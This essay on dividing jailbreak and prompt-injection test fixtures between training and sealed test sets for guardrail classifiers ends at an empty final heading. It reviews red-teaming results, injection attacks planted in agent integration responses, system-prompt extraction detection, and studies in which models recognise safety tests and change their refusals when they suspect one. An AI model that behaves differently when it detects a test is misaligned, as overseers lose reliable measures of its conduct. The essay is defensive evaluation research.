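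MacDermott acknowledges that developers don't choose methods at random, because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next. He also accepts that selection may achieve little when good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models were aligned and they were twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model would have only about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that the methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another helps less.

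The same reasoning applies to refusals if "aligned" means "refuses the whole attack family" and "misaligned" means "refuses only the prompts it trained on". Suppose 30% of candidate fixes are general, meaning they work on the whole family, and that general fixes pass a reserved fixture 90% of the time and narrow fixes 20%. A candidate that passes then has a 66% chance of being general. If every candidate had trained on the fixture, nearly all would pass, and the chance would stay at 30%.

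Selection pressure on refusal tests may be stronger than MacDermott's example suggests, because a developer can train a large model only a few times but could try hundreds of small classifiers, adjusting each in response to the last score. On the other hand, a refusal fixture directly tests something the developer wants. Training on the phishing fixture should at least stop that phishing email, while a model trained to pass an alignment test may have learned only to pass it.

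This second difference strengthens an objection in *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models) × odds before the test.

Training on a test pushes the ratio towards 1, but it may also produce more good models. In the refusal example, selection raises the odds of a good classifier from 3:7 to about 2:1. If training on the failure made 70% of candidates general fixes, the odds would be slightly better, at 7:3, even though passing the test no longer distinguished good candidates from bad ones. The developer would need other fixtures to learn that the proportion had risen to 70%.

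### When the model recognises the test

Keeping a test case out of training preserves its value only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from real ones. The classifier also correctly identified current safety evaluations as tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar internal distinction in six open models. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of it, so a developer can't rule out recognition by reading what a model writes. The test prompts in that study covered mathematics, truthfulness and honesty. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that the ability to detect a test is separate from the tendency to act on it.

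In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) measured refusals directly by running Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they produced the most remarks about testing. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it suggested a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it suggested that the user was testing its safety. Its overall refusal rate was 44.7%, ten points higher than when it didn't mention a test.

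These percentages don't prove that suspecting a test causes refusal, because a blatantly harmful prompt could cause both. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate the two in another open model, QwQ-32B. They identified 5,000 neurons whose activity differed when the model wrote about being tested, then held those neurons at their usual level. Remarks about testing almost disappeared and refusals fell too, even for answers that would not have mentioned a test. The loss of the remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from a part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. Test recognition and refusal share internal components in this model, so a developer who suppresses recognition to get a more natural test may weaken refusals by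 accident.

Recognizing a test can also make a model refuse less. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts when real consequences seem absent. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, among 37 open models, those best at detecting tests were the least affected by how researchers framed a harmful request. Developers therefore can't assume that recognition inflates every refusal score, or correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

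More realistic fixtures should reduce the problem. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often an open model mentioned testing on 444 harmful prompts from five collections. Bare requests drew far more such remarks than realistic prompts with plenty of context, which is another reason to store whole conversations. The remarks became about 1.5 times as common during the model's final stage of reinforcement learning, so a new version of a model may identify a fixture as a test even if the previous version didn't.

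Training data can also teach a model to look for tests. On 6,735 safety prompts, 21% of the answers OLMo's developers used for supervised fine-tuning mentioned a possible test. The researchers think this explains why OLMo mentioned tests more often after that stage. A developer who trains on another model's refusals should check the reasoning for such remarks and remove them.

### The duty to fix a known failure

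Withholding a failure from training can leave users exposed to it. Suppose people try a known attack 1,000 times a week and it works half the time. If the developer reserved every example for testing and did nothing else for three months, the system would give about 6,500 harmful replies. If retraining worked as well as it did for Peng and colleagues, it would cut the weekly number from 500 to about two. Moving one test out of a set of 200 and into training barely changes the precision of the score.

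For a dangerous failure, the developer should therefore fix the system first. But the same comparison favours training on almost every failure considered on its own, so following it each time would eventually use up the whole test set. Reserving only minor failures would avoid that, but the developer would then learn little about serious attacks from the remaining tests.

A developer can sometimes delay retraining the classifier by using a temporary filter to block the exact prompt in circulation. The developer could then test the classifier with the filter switched off. The filter protects users against copies of the prompt, but it isn't enough if a slightly reworded version could cause serious harm.

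The better compromise is to train on the failed test at once and replace it with a new one. First, the developer can run the failed test on any candidate fixes already trained on other failures, since this is the last chance to use it as an unseen attack. After training, it stays in the regression suite but no longer counts towards the estimate for new attacks.

The developer should replace a leaked test prompt with an attack of the same family and similar severity, found by someone who hasn't seen the original or its variants. A prompt generated from the original would bring back the leak. The developer should also choose the replacement without checking whether the current system fails it, because testing a system only on its own failures makes its score artificially low. Running both the old and new versions of the system on the revised set helps keep a change in the test prompts from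 being mistaken for a change in safety.

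## How to divide a fixture library between training and testing

A developer should assign every fixture to the training pool, the development set or the sealed test set. Engineers may train on the fixtures in the training pool or use them to write training data. The developer has to assign the fixtures before anyone writes a fix, because an engineer who has read a fixture can design a fix around it without copying any of its text.

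Governments already recommend a similar division for tests of what models can do. *Best Practice* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to keep three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The Network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute's checklist for its capability tests also covers data leakage. The Network's guidance excludes red-teaming and refusal tests, and it uses "tuning" to mean adjusting prompts and settings rather than training, so a developer has to adapt it.

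An adapted procedure could run as follows:

1. Record each fixture's attack family, source, author or generating model, date, and seed (the original attack from which someone made variants).
2. Link fixtures that share a seed or nearly duplicate each other, and treat each linked group as a single unit.
3. Draw lots to decide which groups go into which part.
4. Put harmless counterparts in the same part as the attacks they resemble.
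5. Give the sealed set to someone who doesn't build fixes, and log every run.
6. Choose a fix on the development set, freeze it, then run the sealed set.
7. Retire fixtures that engineers have seen, and replace them with new attacks.

### Grouping fixtures that belong together

Training on a variant of a sealed fixture leaks the test, so a fixture and all its variants have to go into the same part of the library. Good records make this easy for variants the developer generated. They don't help when two red-teamers submit nearly the same attack, or when someone copies one from a public website. The developer then has to search for near-duplicates.

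One method compares runs of words. If A and B are the sets of three-word runs in two prompts, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two prompts together. "How can I tell whether this email really came from my bank?" contains ten three-word runs. Changing "email" to "text" alters three of them, so the two versions share 7 of 13 and J is 0.54. But "Is there a way to check that my bank sent this message?" has no run in common with either version, so its overlap is zero although the question is almost the same.

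Embeddings can catch that kind of rewording. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar vectors to prompts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so the developer should read a sample of pairs at several levels of similarity and see where real duplicates stop appearing. Linking too many fixtures is safer than linking too few, because a false link only puts two unrelated fixtures in the same part, while a missed link can leak a test into training. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong in one group. With a very loose cut-off, these chains can join most of the library into one group, and someone then has to check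 the weakest links by hand.

Similarity searches are much worse at finding a shared technique. One fixture might ask a character in a story for a phishing email, and another might ask the narrator of a game for a forged invoice. The wording and subjects differ, but both use role-play, so a classifier trained on one may block the other. Meanwhile, the phishing fixture can have a similar embedding to a bank customer's harmless question about phishing. A reviewer therefore has to read each fixture and assign its attack family based on how the attack works. The tool that Piet and colleagues built to find new attacks could help, because it separates the disguise in a prompt from the request underneath.

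Removing duplicates still leaves clues about where a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examined 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections. About 10.5% were exact duplicates shared between collections, all of them harmless. A classifier using a language model's internal activity could name the collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. A guardrail classifier can learn the same clues, such as the layout of one team's reports, and rely on them instead of signs of an attack.

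### What each split tests

A random split of seed groups is the easiest to make, but the training and test fixtures will still share sources, authors and techniques. Other ways of splitting the fixtures measure different things.

| What differs between training and test | What the result estimates | What can still make it too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed group only, drawn at random | Performance on new examples of familiar attacks | Shared sources, authors and techniques |
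| Source, such as customer reports or a public collection | Performance on attacks that arrive by another route | Sources that copied from each other |
| Author or generating model | Whether the fix depends on one writer's habits | Authors who worked from the same examples |
| Date, with older attacks used for training | Performance on attacks that appear later | Old attacks that people submit again |
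| Attack family | Performance on techniques absent from training | Closely related techniques listed as separate families |

The relevant date for the date split is when the attack first appeared, which may be long before someone added it to the library. An attack published two years ago is a poor test of performance on future attacks, even if it was added yesterday.

Fomin measured how much the choice of split can matter by training simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, first with random splits and then with one whole collection left out at a time. He evaluated them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole collections left out, so the share of attack-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

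The gap varied a lot between collections. On one, accuracy was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on other prompts from that collection and 69.1% when it hadn't. On another, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. These comparisons used somewhat different samples of each collection, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap.

Fomin combined two of the 18 collections before splitting because both asked the model to reveal a password and used an identical system prompt. A developer should do the same with overlapping sources. He warns that leaving out a collection will understate the problem if others were built the same way, and that the test doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the classifier.

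*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a simpler version of this design, with two ways of dividing jailbreak data from nine sources. In the first, the researchers mixed all nine sources and split the prompts at random. In the second, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five. A developer who runs both tests can see how much of a good score depends on familiar sources.

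A single split often cannot separate fixtures by both technique family and source, because one red-teamer may have used several techniques and several red-teamers may have used the same one. The developer can instead reserve some families and some sources, and train only on fixtures that come from no reserved family or source. The remaining fixtures form three tests. Fixtures from a familiar family but a reserved source show the effect of a new source. Those from a reserved family but a familiar source show the effect of a new technique, and those from a reserved family and a reserved source give the hardest test. The developer should report the three scores separately, since an average would depend mainly on how many fixtures each test contained.

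Developers should also say which split produced a published score. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports nearly perfect results on two sets of prompt injection attacks. It adds that both sets are splits of data used for training, so the scores don't show how the model would handle new attacks. For the cybersecurity tests, it says only that the data don't overlap with the training set. That rules out copied prompts, but the training and test data could still contain the same techniques.

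### An example with twelve families

Suppose a library contains 12 attack families with 100 fixtures each. The developer randomly assigns seven families (700 fixtures) to the training pool, two (200) to the development set and three (300) to the sealed set. The sealed set is 25% of the library, which is within the range the Network suggests, although the Network also notes that the number of items usually matters more than the percentage.

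The engineers train a classifier on the first seven families and choose a version using the next two. The chosen version then blocks all 300 sealed attacks. It might still miss others, so the developer needs to know how high the true miss rate could be.

If the classifier misses a share p of attacks, the probability that it catches n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

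(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

The answer depends on what counts as an independent attack.

| Independent unit | n | 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> | What a perfect score supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixture | 300 | 0.990 | A miss rate of at most 1.0% |
| Seed, with 20 near-identical variants each | 15 | 0.819 | A miss rate of at most 18.1% |
| Attack family | 3 | 0.368 | A catch rate of at least 36.8% for new families |

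The first row applies if the 300 fixtures are independent random draws from the attacks the developer wants to predict. If they instead come from 15 seeds with 20 nearly identical variants each, the classifier will usually catch or miss all the variants of a seed together. The test then amounts to 15 observations, and the second row applies, provided the seeds are independent random draws. Most real libraries fall between these two cases, and the seed-based figure is safer to report.

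Both of those bounds apply only to further attacks from the three sealed families. A claim about other unseen families needs the third row, which assumes that the three are random draws from all the families the system will face. Drawing lots makes them a fair sample of the 12 families in the library, but not of techniques that nobody has invented yet. The developer also has to decide beforehand what counts as catching a family, such as blocking at least 95 of its 100 fixtures.

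Adding more variants would not improve the third bound. A developer would need 14 sealed families, all caught, to support a catch rate of 80%, and 29 to support 90%. Sealing all 12 families in this library would support only 78% and leave none for training.

The developer can learn more from the nine families outside the sealed set by training nine times and leaving out a different family each time, as Fomin did with collections. This shows which techniques the training method handles badly. However, the nine classifiers share most of their training data, so their results are not independent, and none of them is the classifier the developer will release. Fomin's simple classifiers each took minutes to train, but Sangfor needs 16 hours for each round of retraining, so nine rounds in sequence would take six days.

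This division also doesn't test new attacks from the seven families used for training. Holding back one seed from each family, with all its variants, would provide that test. If the families are the same size and each has five seeds, this removes 140 of the 700 training fixtures. A perfect score on seven independent seeds supports a miss rate of at most 35%, which is a weak guarantee, but the test is enough to reveal a fix that works only on its training examples.

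### Keeping the sealed set hidden

The safest arrangement is for a separate person or team to own the sealed set. Engineers submit a classifier, the owner runs it on the set, and the engineers learn only whether it passed. The owner should store the prompts, the model's replies and the grading notes where engineers can't read them, because a reply can reveal most of the prompt's content.

An outside organisation can also hold the tests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has launched a programme in which one group supplies private test data, another supplies models, and the agency runs the tests without showing the data to the model developers. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model, so it is too early to say how well it works. A developer who used this arrangement for safety fixtures would still need to check that the host could store dangerous prompts securely.

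Developers can keep some test material secret and still allow outside scrutiny. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, keeping the rest hidden, and releasing solutions only on request. CAISI also limits internet access during its own tests, and runs coding evaluations fully offline, because AI agents have looked up answers. A developer testing an agent against published attacks should limit the agent's internet access too.

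Sealed fixtures can also leak through the developer's own logs. Sangfor searches its customers' traffic for clusters of unusual conversations and turns the confirmed threats into training data. If someone ran 300 sealed attacks through the normal service, a similar search could pull them into the training pool. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends labelling every log with the purpose of the run, such as debugging, development or final test. Any process that collects training data should then exclude the traffic labelled as test traffic.

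Developers can also detect leaks with a canary string, a long random code that they place in every copy of a test file and nowhere else. Searching for the code can keep the file out of a training set. If the file gets through, the developer can check whether a model has learned the code. According to *The benchmark leak* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, the check compares the probability the model gives the canary with the probabilities it gives random codes of the same length. Without a leak, the canary has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all of 999 random codes.

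Anyone who wants to hide a leak can delete the canary first. tianpan.co argues that most leaks are accidental, but accidents can remove the canary too. A script may copy only the prompt field and leave the canary behind. Putting the canary inside the prompt would solve this but could help a model recognise the test. A language model that writes variants also won't normally reproduce the canary. The probability check needs a model that generates text, so it won't work on a classifier that outputs only a score. The developer should therefore also have the owner compare every new training file with the sealed set, using the same duplicate search as before.

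The owner's log should record who requested each run, which version they tested, when and why, and what they learned. It makes it possible to count runs, which matters because every verdict tells the engineers something about the set. Suppose the rule is that a classifier must catch all 15 sealed seeds, and engineers may make up to four attempts per release. If they learn only that an attempt failed, the 5% chance of error has to cover all four attempts, so each gets 1.25%. The bound becomes

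1 − 0.0125<sup>1/15</sup> = 25%,

compared with 18% for a single attempt. If the engineers also learned which seeds failed, they could design the next attempt around them and this calculation would no longer hold.

### Retiring and replacing fixtures

A sealed fixture is exposed once someone who builds fixes has read it or engineers have used it to diagnose a failure. The owner should then retire the whole seed group, since the variants reveal the same attack. If the technique was new to the engineers, the entire family is exposed, and the example above would have only two families left. A perfect score on two families supports a catch rate of only 22% for new families. If a dangerous sealed attack gets past the candidate, the owner should move its seed group to the training pool at once and record its loss from the test set.

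A model's passing a sealed fixture is a poor reason to retire it. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI filtered a public set of jailbreak tests to remove prompts that all its models, including older ones, had answered safely. Because its earlier tests had become too easy, it also created a harder set from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. Hard tests help to distinguish between strong models, but OpenAI points out that error rates on the harder set don't represent average traffic. A sealed set filtered this way would also no longer be the random sample of attacks that the bounds require. A developer who wants harder tests can add them as a separate set and leave the original unchanged.

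New sealed fixtures should come from red-teamers who haven't read the training pool. Automated attackers can supply many more. Wallace and colleagues compared one such attacker, GPT-Red, with human red-teamers on scenarios that differed from its training. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans did so in 13%. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in its safety testing of GPT-5.6.

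OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. Wallace and colleagues ran the tests in situations kept out of training, so the results show that the model's resistance carries over to new situations. They are weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker that uses different methods. A developer with one automated attacker could use it to generate the training attacks and have people or an unrelated model write the held-out test attacks.

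New fixtures also provide a date test without extra work. Before assigning the month's new attacks to any part, the owner can run the classifier already in service on all of them. That classifier can't have trained on these attacks because they were recorded after it was trained.

### Harmless prompts in every part

Each part of the library needs benign counterparts to its attacks, split by the same rules as the attacks. If an attack and its counterpart were in different parts, the one used for training would leak information about the one held out for testing.

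Every source should also supply both attacks and harmless prompts where possible. In Fomin's data, six collections contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts. A classifier that recognised one of these collections could label its prompts correctly from the source alone.

The danger is clearest in his results on a collection of harmless emails from Enron. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails when it had trained on others from the same collection and 17.4% when it hadn't. If a developer tests for false alarms only on sources the classifier trained on, a new customer's ordinary documents could trigger far more false alarms than expected.

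Some counterparts should be deliberately difficult. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in prompt injection attacks. Prompts like these reveal when a classifier has learned to block particular words.

The developer also needs ordinary prompts in realistic proportions, because a classifier that handles difficult counterparts well could still annoy many users. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, and had the new model regenerate the last reply. It used these replies to estimate how often the new model would produce forbidden content. A developer could count wrongful refusals the same way. OpenAI warns that traffic changes over time, so the developer needs to replace the conversations regularly.

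These sets have to be large. By the same formula as before, supporting a claim that the false positive rate is at most 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent harmless prompts, none of them blocked.

### A rule for release

The developer should write down the conditions for release before testing a candidate, and must also fix the blocking threshold by then if the candidate is a guardrail classifier. Fomin found that the best threshold was 0.01 for one collection and 0.73 for another, so choosing it after seeing the test results would make almost any classifier look better. *Confidently Wrong* cites an evaluation that avoids this by setting one threshold for all its datasets at a low false positive rate.

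The limits below are examples, and a developer would adjust them to the harm involved.

| Test, in order | Condition for release |
| --- | --- |
| The new failure | No failures in 59 runs of the original fixture, and no misses on seeds from the same family that were held out of training |
| Old fixtures | No dangerous attack that the current version stops gets through, and every family stays above a fixed minimum catch rate |
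| Harmless prompts | At most 5% of benign counterparts and 0.1% of ordinary prompts blocked |
| Sealed set | Results not clearly worse than the current version's, on attacks or on harmless prompts |

The 59 runs come from the same formula, since passing all of them supports a failure rate below 5% per run. They are needed when the answering model's replies to the same prompt vary, but a classifier that always gives a prompt the same score needs only one run.

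The fixed minimum for old fixtures prevents the slow decline that Sangfor's gate would allow. If an old fixture fails unexpectedly, a person should rerun and check it before it blocks a release.

The developer should test candidates on the sealed set last, so that those with obvious faults don't use up its limited runs. The pass condition compares each candidate with the version already in service, because blocking a candidate for a poor absolute score could leave users with a worse version. The developer should still use the absolute score, with its bound, for any public claim about safety.

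The comparison should count seeds. Suppose the two versions give different results on five of the 15 sealed seeds, and the candidate does worse on all five. If the versions were equally good, the candidate would do worse on all five about 3% of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup>), so blocking the release is reasonable. With four such seeds, the chance is about 6%. A set this small can detect only a large deterioration, so the owner should consider the severity of each new miss as well as the count.

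An emergency may justify delaying the last step. If people are already using a dangerous attack, the developer can release a fix that passes the first three tests and run the sealed set the same day. If the fix has made other attacks easier, the developer can return to the old classifier and block the known attack with a temporary filter while engineers try again.

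## Whether fixes reach attacks that were not trained on

A developer who trains on a failed test wants the fix to stop other attacks too. Whether it stops them depends on how much they differ from the training data. The phishing fixture can illustrate four degrees of difference.

| Distance from the training data | Example |
| --- | --- |
| New wording | Someone else writes the same story and makes the same request |
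| New request in the same family | A character in a story supplies a forged invoice |
| New family | The user asks for the phishing email without role-play, for instance in an encoded form |
| Adaptive attacker | Someone tries the repaired system, sees what it blocks and changes method |

A developer can measure the first three distances with stored fixtures, but the fourth requires people or programs to attack the repaired system. Most of the good results so far are at the second distance, such as the 99.6% reduction Peng and colleagues achieved on new requests from families they had trained on.

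### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied whether fixes reach new attacks that are similar to those trained on. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the team built a system that continues stories. One model received three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next, and a classifier blocked that sentence if it described an injury to a character. The team chose injuries because contractors could recognise them without special training.

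The researchers started with a classifier trained on ordinary story snippets, then collected attacks in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand that contained an injury but got a low score from the classifier. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier missed. This gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors used a tool that suggested changes of wording, which gave another 4,904.

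After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far. They removed an equal number of ordinary snippets to keep the training set at 166,210 examples, so that no version had the advantage of more data.

Contractors with the tool took an average of 13 minutes to beat the first version and 26 minutes to beat the last. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. Each version in between also took longer to beat with the tool than the one before it. Training on handwritten and paraphrased attacks therefore gave some protection against attacks made in a new way. The attacks that beat the last version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that the training hadn't fixed.

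The training made no visible difference to failures on ordinary text. The researchers collected 100,033 new snippets not written as attacks, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first and last versions of the classifier each missed two of these. But the test could hardly have detected an improvement, because a classifier with the original miss rate would catch all 2,447 by chance about 14% of the time.

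Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, gave a more negative account later that year in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under his LessWrong username, dmz (2022). The team had come to suspect that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning features specific to its own attack set. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, so a classifier could learn to flag text that resembled their work without getting better at recognising injuries in other text.

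The blocking threshold makes this plausible. The classifiers blocked any snippet with a score above about 0.2%, so raising the score of attack-like text from 0.1% to 0.3% would be enough to block it. In a follow-up test with an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier labeled more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets reserved for validation harmless, though about two-thirds of those snippets contained an injury. It may have learned to give such snippets slightly higher scores without learning to recognize the injuries in them.

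Redwood did not report a direct test of this explanation, but its data would have allowed one. Reviewers judged about 250 of the 1,584 snippets in the final tool-assisted test set to be harmless. If the last classifier blocked those much more often than the first one did, it had probably learned the style of the attacks. Any developer can run the same check by asking red-teamers to write some harmless prompts in the style they use for attacks.

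dmz also does not present the project as proof that adversarial training fails. The classifiers were too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 attacks, and the team updated the model only once while collecting attacks with the tool. Retraining after many small batches would have made familiar tactics stop working and pushed contractors towards new ones. The contractors also wrote mostly borderline injuries, because the instructions rewarded low scores rather than serious harm. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found an unmistakable injury that the classifier scored at 0.10%.

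### New settings and new authors

An attack can differ from the training data in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested some of these differences separately. They work at StackOne Technologies, a software vendor, and built a guardrail classifier called AgentRedGuard. It screens the responses an AI agent reads from integrations (outside services such as email, calendars and customer databases) and blocks any that contain an attacker's instructions. They trained it on 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless responses.

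| What training left out | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- |
| Four integrations | 99.2% |
| Attacks written by Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% |
| Attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% |
| Attacks read in one integration that cause harm in another | 88.2% |
| One of three attack types | 81.7–88.6%, depending on the type |

In the first row, the classifier caught 132 of 133 attacks and flagged none of 110 harmless responses from realistic runs. The integrations were new to it, but the attacks were of the same types as the training attacks and came from the same generating process, so the result measures performance on new examples of familiar attacks more than on new kinds of attack. The 133 attacks also came from only four integrations, which makes the result less certain than the sample size implies.

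Changing the author of the attacks made more difference. Two Claude models had written all the training attacks. The share of attacks that the classifier missed rose from under 1% to 14.5% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote them and 10% when Gemini 3 Flash did. Leaving out an attack type had about as large an effect, with the classifier missing between 11% and 18%. Splitting a library by author or generating model can reveal this dependence on one writer's habits.

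Dingeto and Leeney also ran complete tasks with three target models. They repeated attacks that had worked without the classifier, this time with it switched on, and the success rate fell from 86–88% to 10–11%. More attacks still got through than a 99.2% detection rate would suggest. The detection tests counted only responses that carried the attack's content, whereas the full runs measured whether the attack achieved its purpose. Because the attacks were the same in both conditions, the runs don't show how an attacker would adapt to the classifier.

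### Leaving out a whole family

Two other papers report even better results on attack families that were absent from training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attempts to make a model reveal its standing instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, the classifier caught between 99.9% and 100% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false positives. All four families have the same goal, so a classifier that recognises the goal doesn't need to have been trained on the method. A general guardrail has no single goal to look for because it has to recognise many kinds of harm.

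*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports that a defence may not need attack examples. The method selects some of the answering model's attention heads, which control which earlier words influence the next one, and adjusts their strength. The researchers trained one version on plainly worded harmful requests, handwritten jailbreaks and automatically optimised attacks, and each of the others on just one type.

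| Harmful training examples | Average share of attacks rejected | Over-refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three kinds | 96.58% | 10.08% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| Optimised attacks only | 97.18% | 11.44% |

The version trained on plain requests did almost as well as the version trained on everything. In contrast, Jiang and colleagues' base model learned to refuse direct requests but still answered most disguised ones. This may be because adjusting a few existing components mainly strengthens refusals the model has already learned, while Jiang and colleagues had to teach refusal from the beginning. However, the table gives averages, which can hide a family of attacks that the defence handles badly.

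### Qwen3Guard on new prompts

Released guardrails can do much worse on new prompts than on public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public guardrail classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that it generalised best.

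The two sets contained different shares of harmless prompts, which distorts these comparisons. Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that rarely blocks anything would get nearly all the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy would be much higher on the public set even if it caught the same share of attacks in both.

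Young also gives each classifier's accuracy on all the harmful prompts and on all the harmless ones, which makes it possible to estimate how many attacks each classifier caught in each set. The ranges in the table allow for uncertainty about the ten harmless new prompts.

| Classifier | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
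| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

When only attacks are counted, Qwen3Guard's fall is just as large, but Llama Guard 3's 26-point fall disappears because it caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the attacks in each.

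The smaller Granite model's steady result is therefore only weak evidence in its favor, because its accuracy on the public prompts was already low. It classified 49.9% of all the harmful prompts correctly and passed 12.5% as safe. Young's software could not read a verdict for the rest, more than a third, partly because the model sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. IBM's larger model caught about as many of the new attacks and far more of the public ones, so a developer who chose the guardrail with the smallest fall in accuracy would have picked the worse of the two.

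The 145 prompts count as unseen because Young wrote them for the study. Young did not examine any classifier's training data, so the claim that Qwen3Guard had trained on the public prompts is an inference from the size of the fall. Young acknowledges that this contamination can't be proven, and that the fall could instead come from a change in the kind of prompt.

The kind of prompt certainly changed. More than half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research work, while most prompts in JailbreakBench, one of the public collections, asked for harmful things openly. Being public didn't make a prompt easy for most of the classifiers. Across all ten, error rates were between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's harmful categories, but 55% and 57% on two other public collections. Qwen3Guard did well on the collections where the others did poorly, so these results don't rule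 out contamination in its case.

Some of the new prompts may also have the wrong label. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow. The labellers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, but their standard may differ from a given guardrail's policy. With only 145 prompts, a few dozen doubtful labels would change the result considerably.

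Two more test sets would help separate the explanations. One would contain new prompts in the style of the public collections. If Qwen3Guard did badly on these, it probably memorised particular prompts. The other would contain the public requests rewritten as business or research questions. If it did badly only on these, it probably learned to recognise openly harmful language and little else.

### Why AgentRedGuard did better

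AgentRedGuard caught at least 82% of attacks even when a whole attack type was missing from its training data, while Qwen3Guard caught about a third of Young's new attacks. Easier attacks don't explain the difference. When Dingeto and Leeney ran four publicly available guardrails on their 133 held-out attacks, the guardrails caught between 0% and 9.8% of them.

The more likely reason is that AgentRedGuard's training and test attacks were closely related. The same process generated both, and the models that wrote them worked from the same definitions of five attack types. Dingeto and Leeney acknowledge that the attacks share phrases and formatting, and they chose a small classifier partly because it could learn these surface features. Leaving out one type removes its examples, but many of the shared features remain in the other two.

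The test of Qwen3Guard combined a new author, a new style and perhaps a different policy. The change was even larger for the four guardrails that failed on AgentRedBench, because their developers had not trained any of them to find instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

AgentRedBench therefore estimates how well a fix will handle the next attack from a known source, while Young's comparison is closer to measuring how well it will handle the first attacks from a new source. Running AgentRedGuard on attacks that another team collected independently would show how much of its advantage remains. A developer can get similar evidence by splitting a fixture library by both family and source.

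### Attackers who adapt

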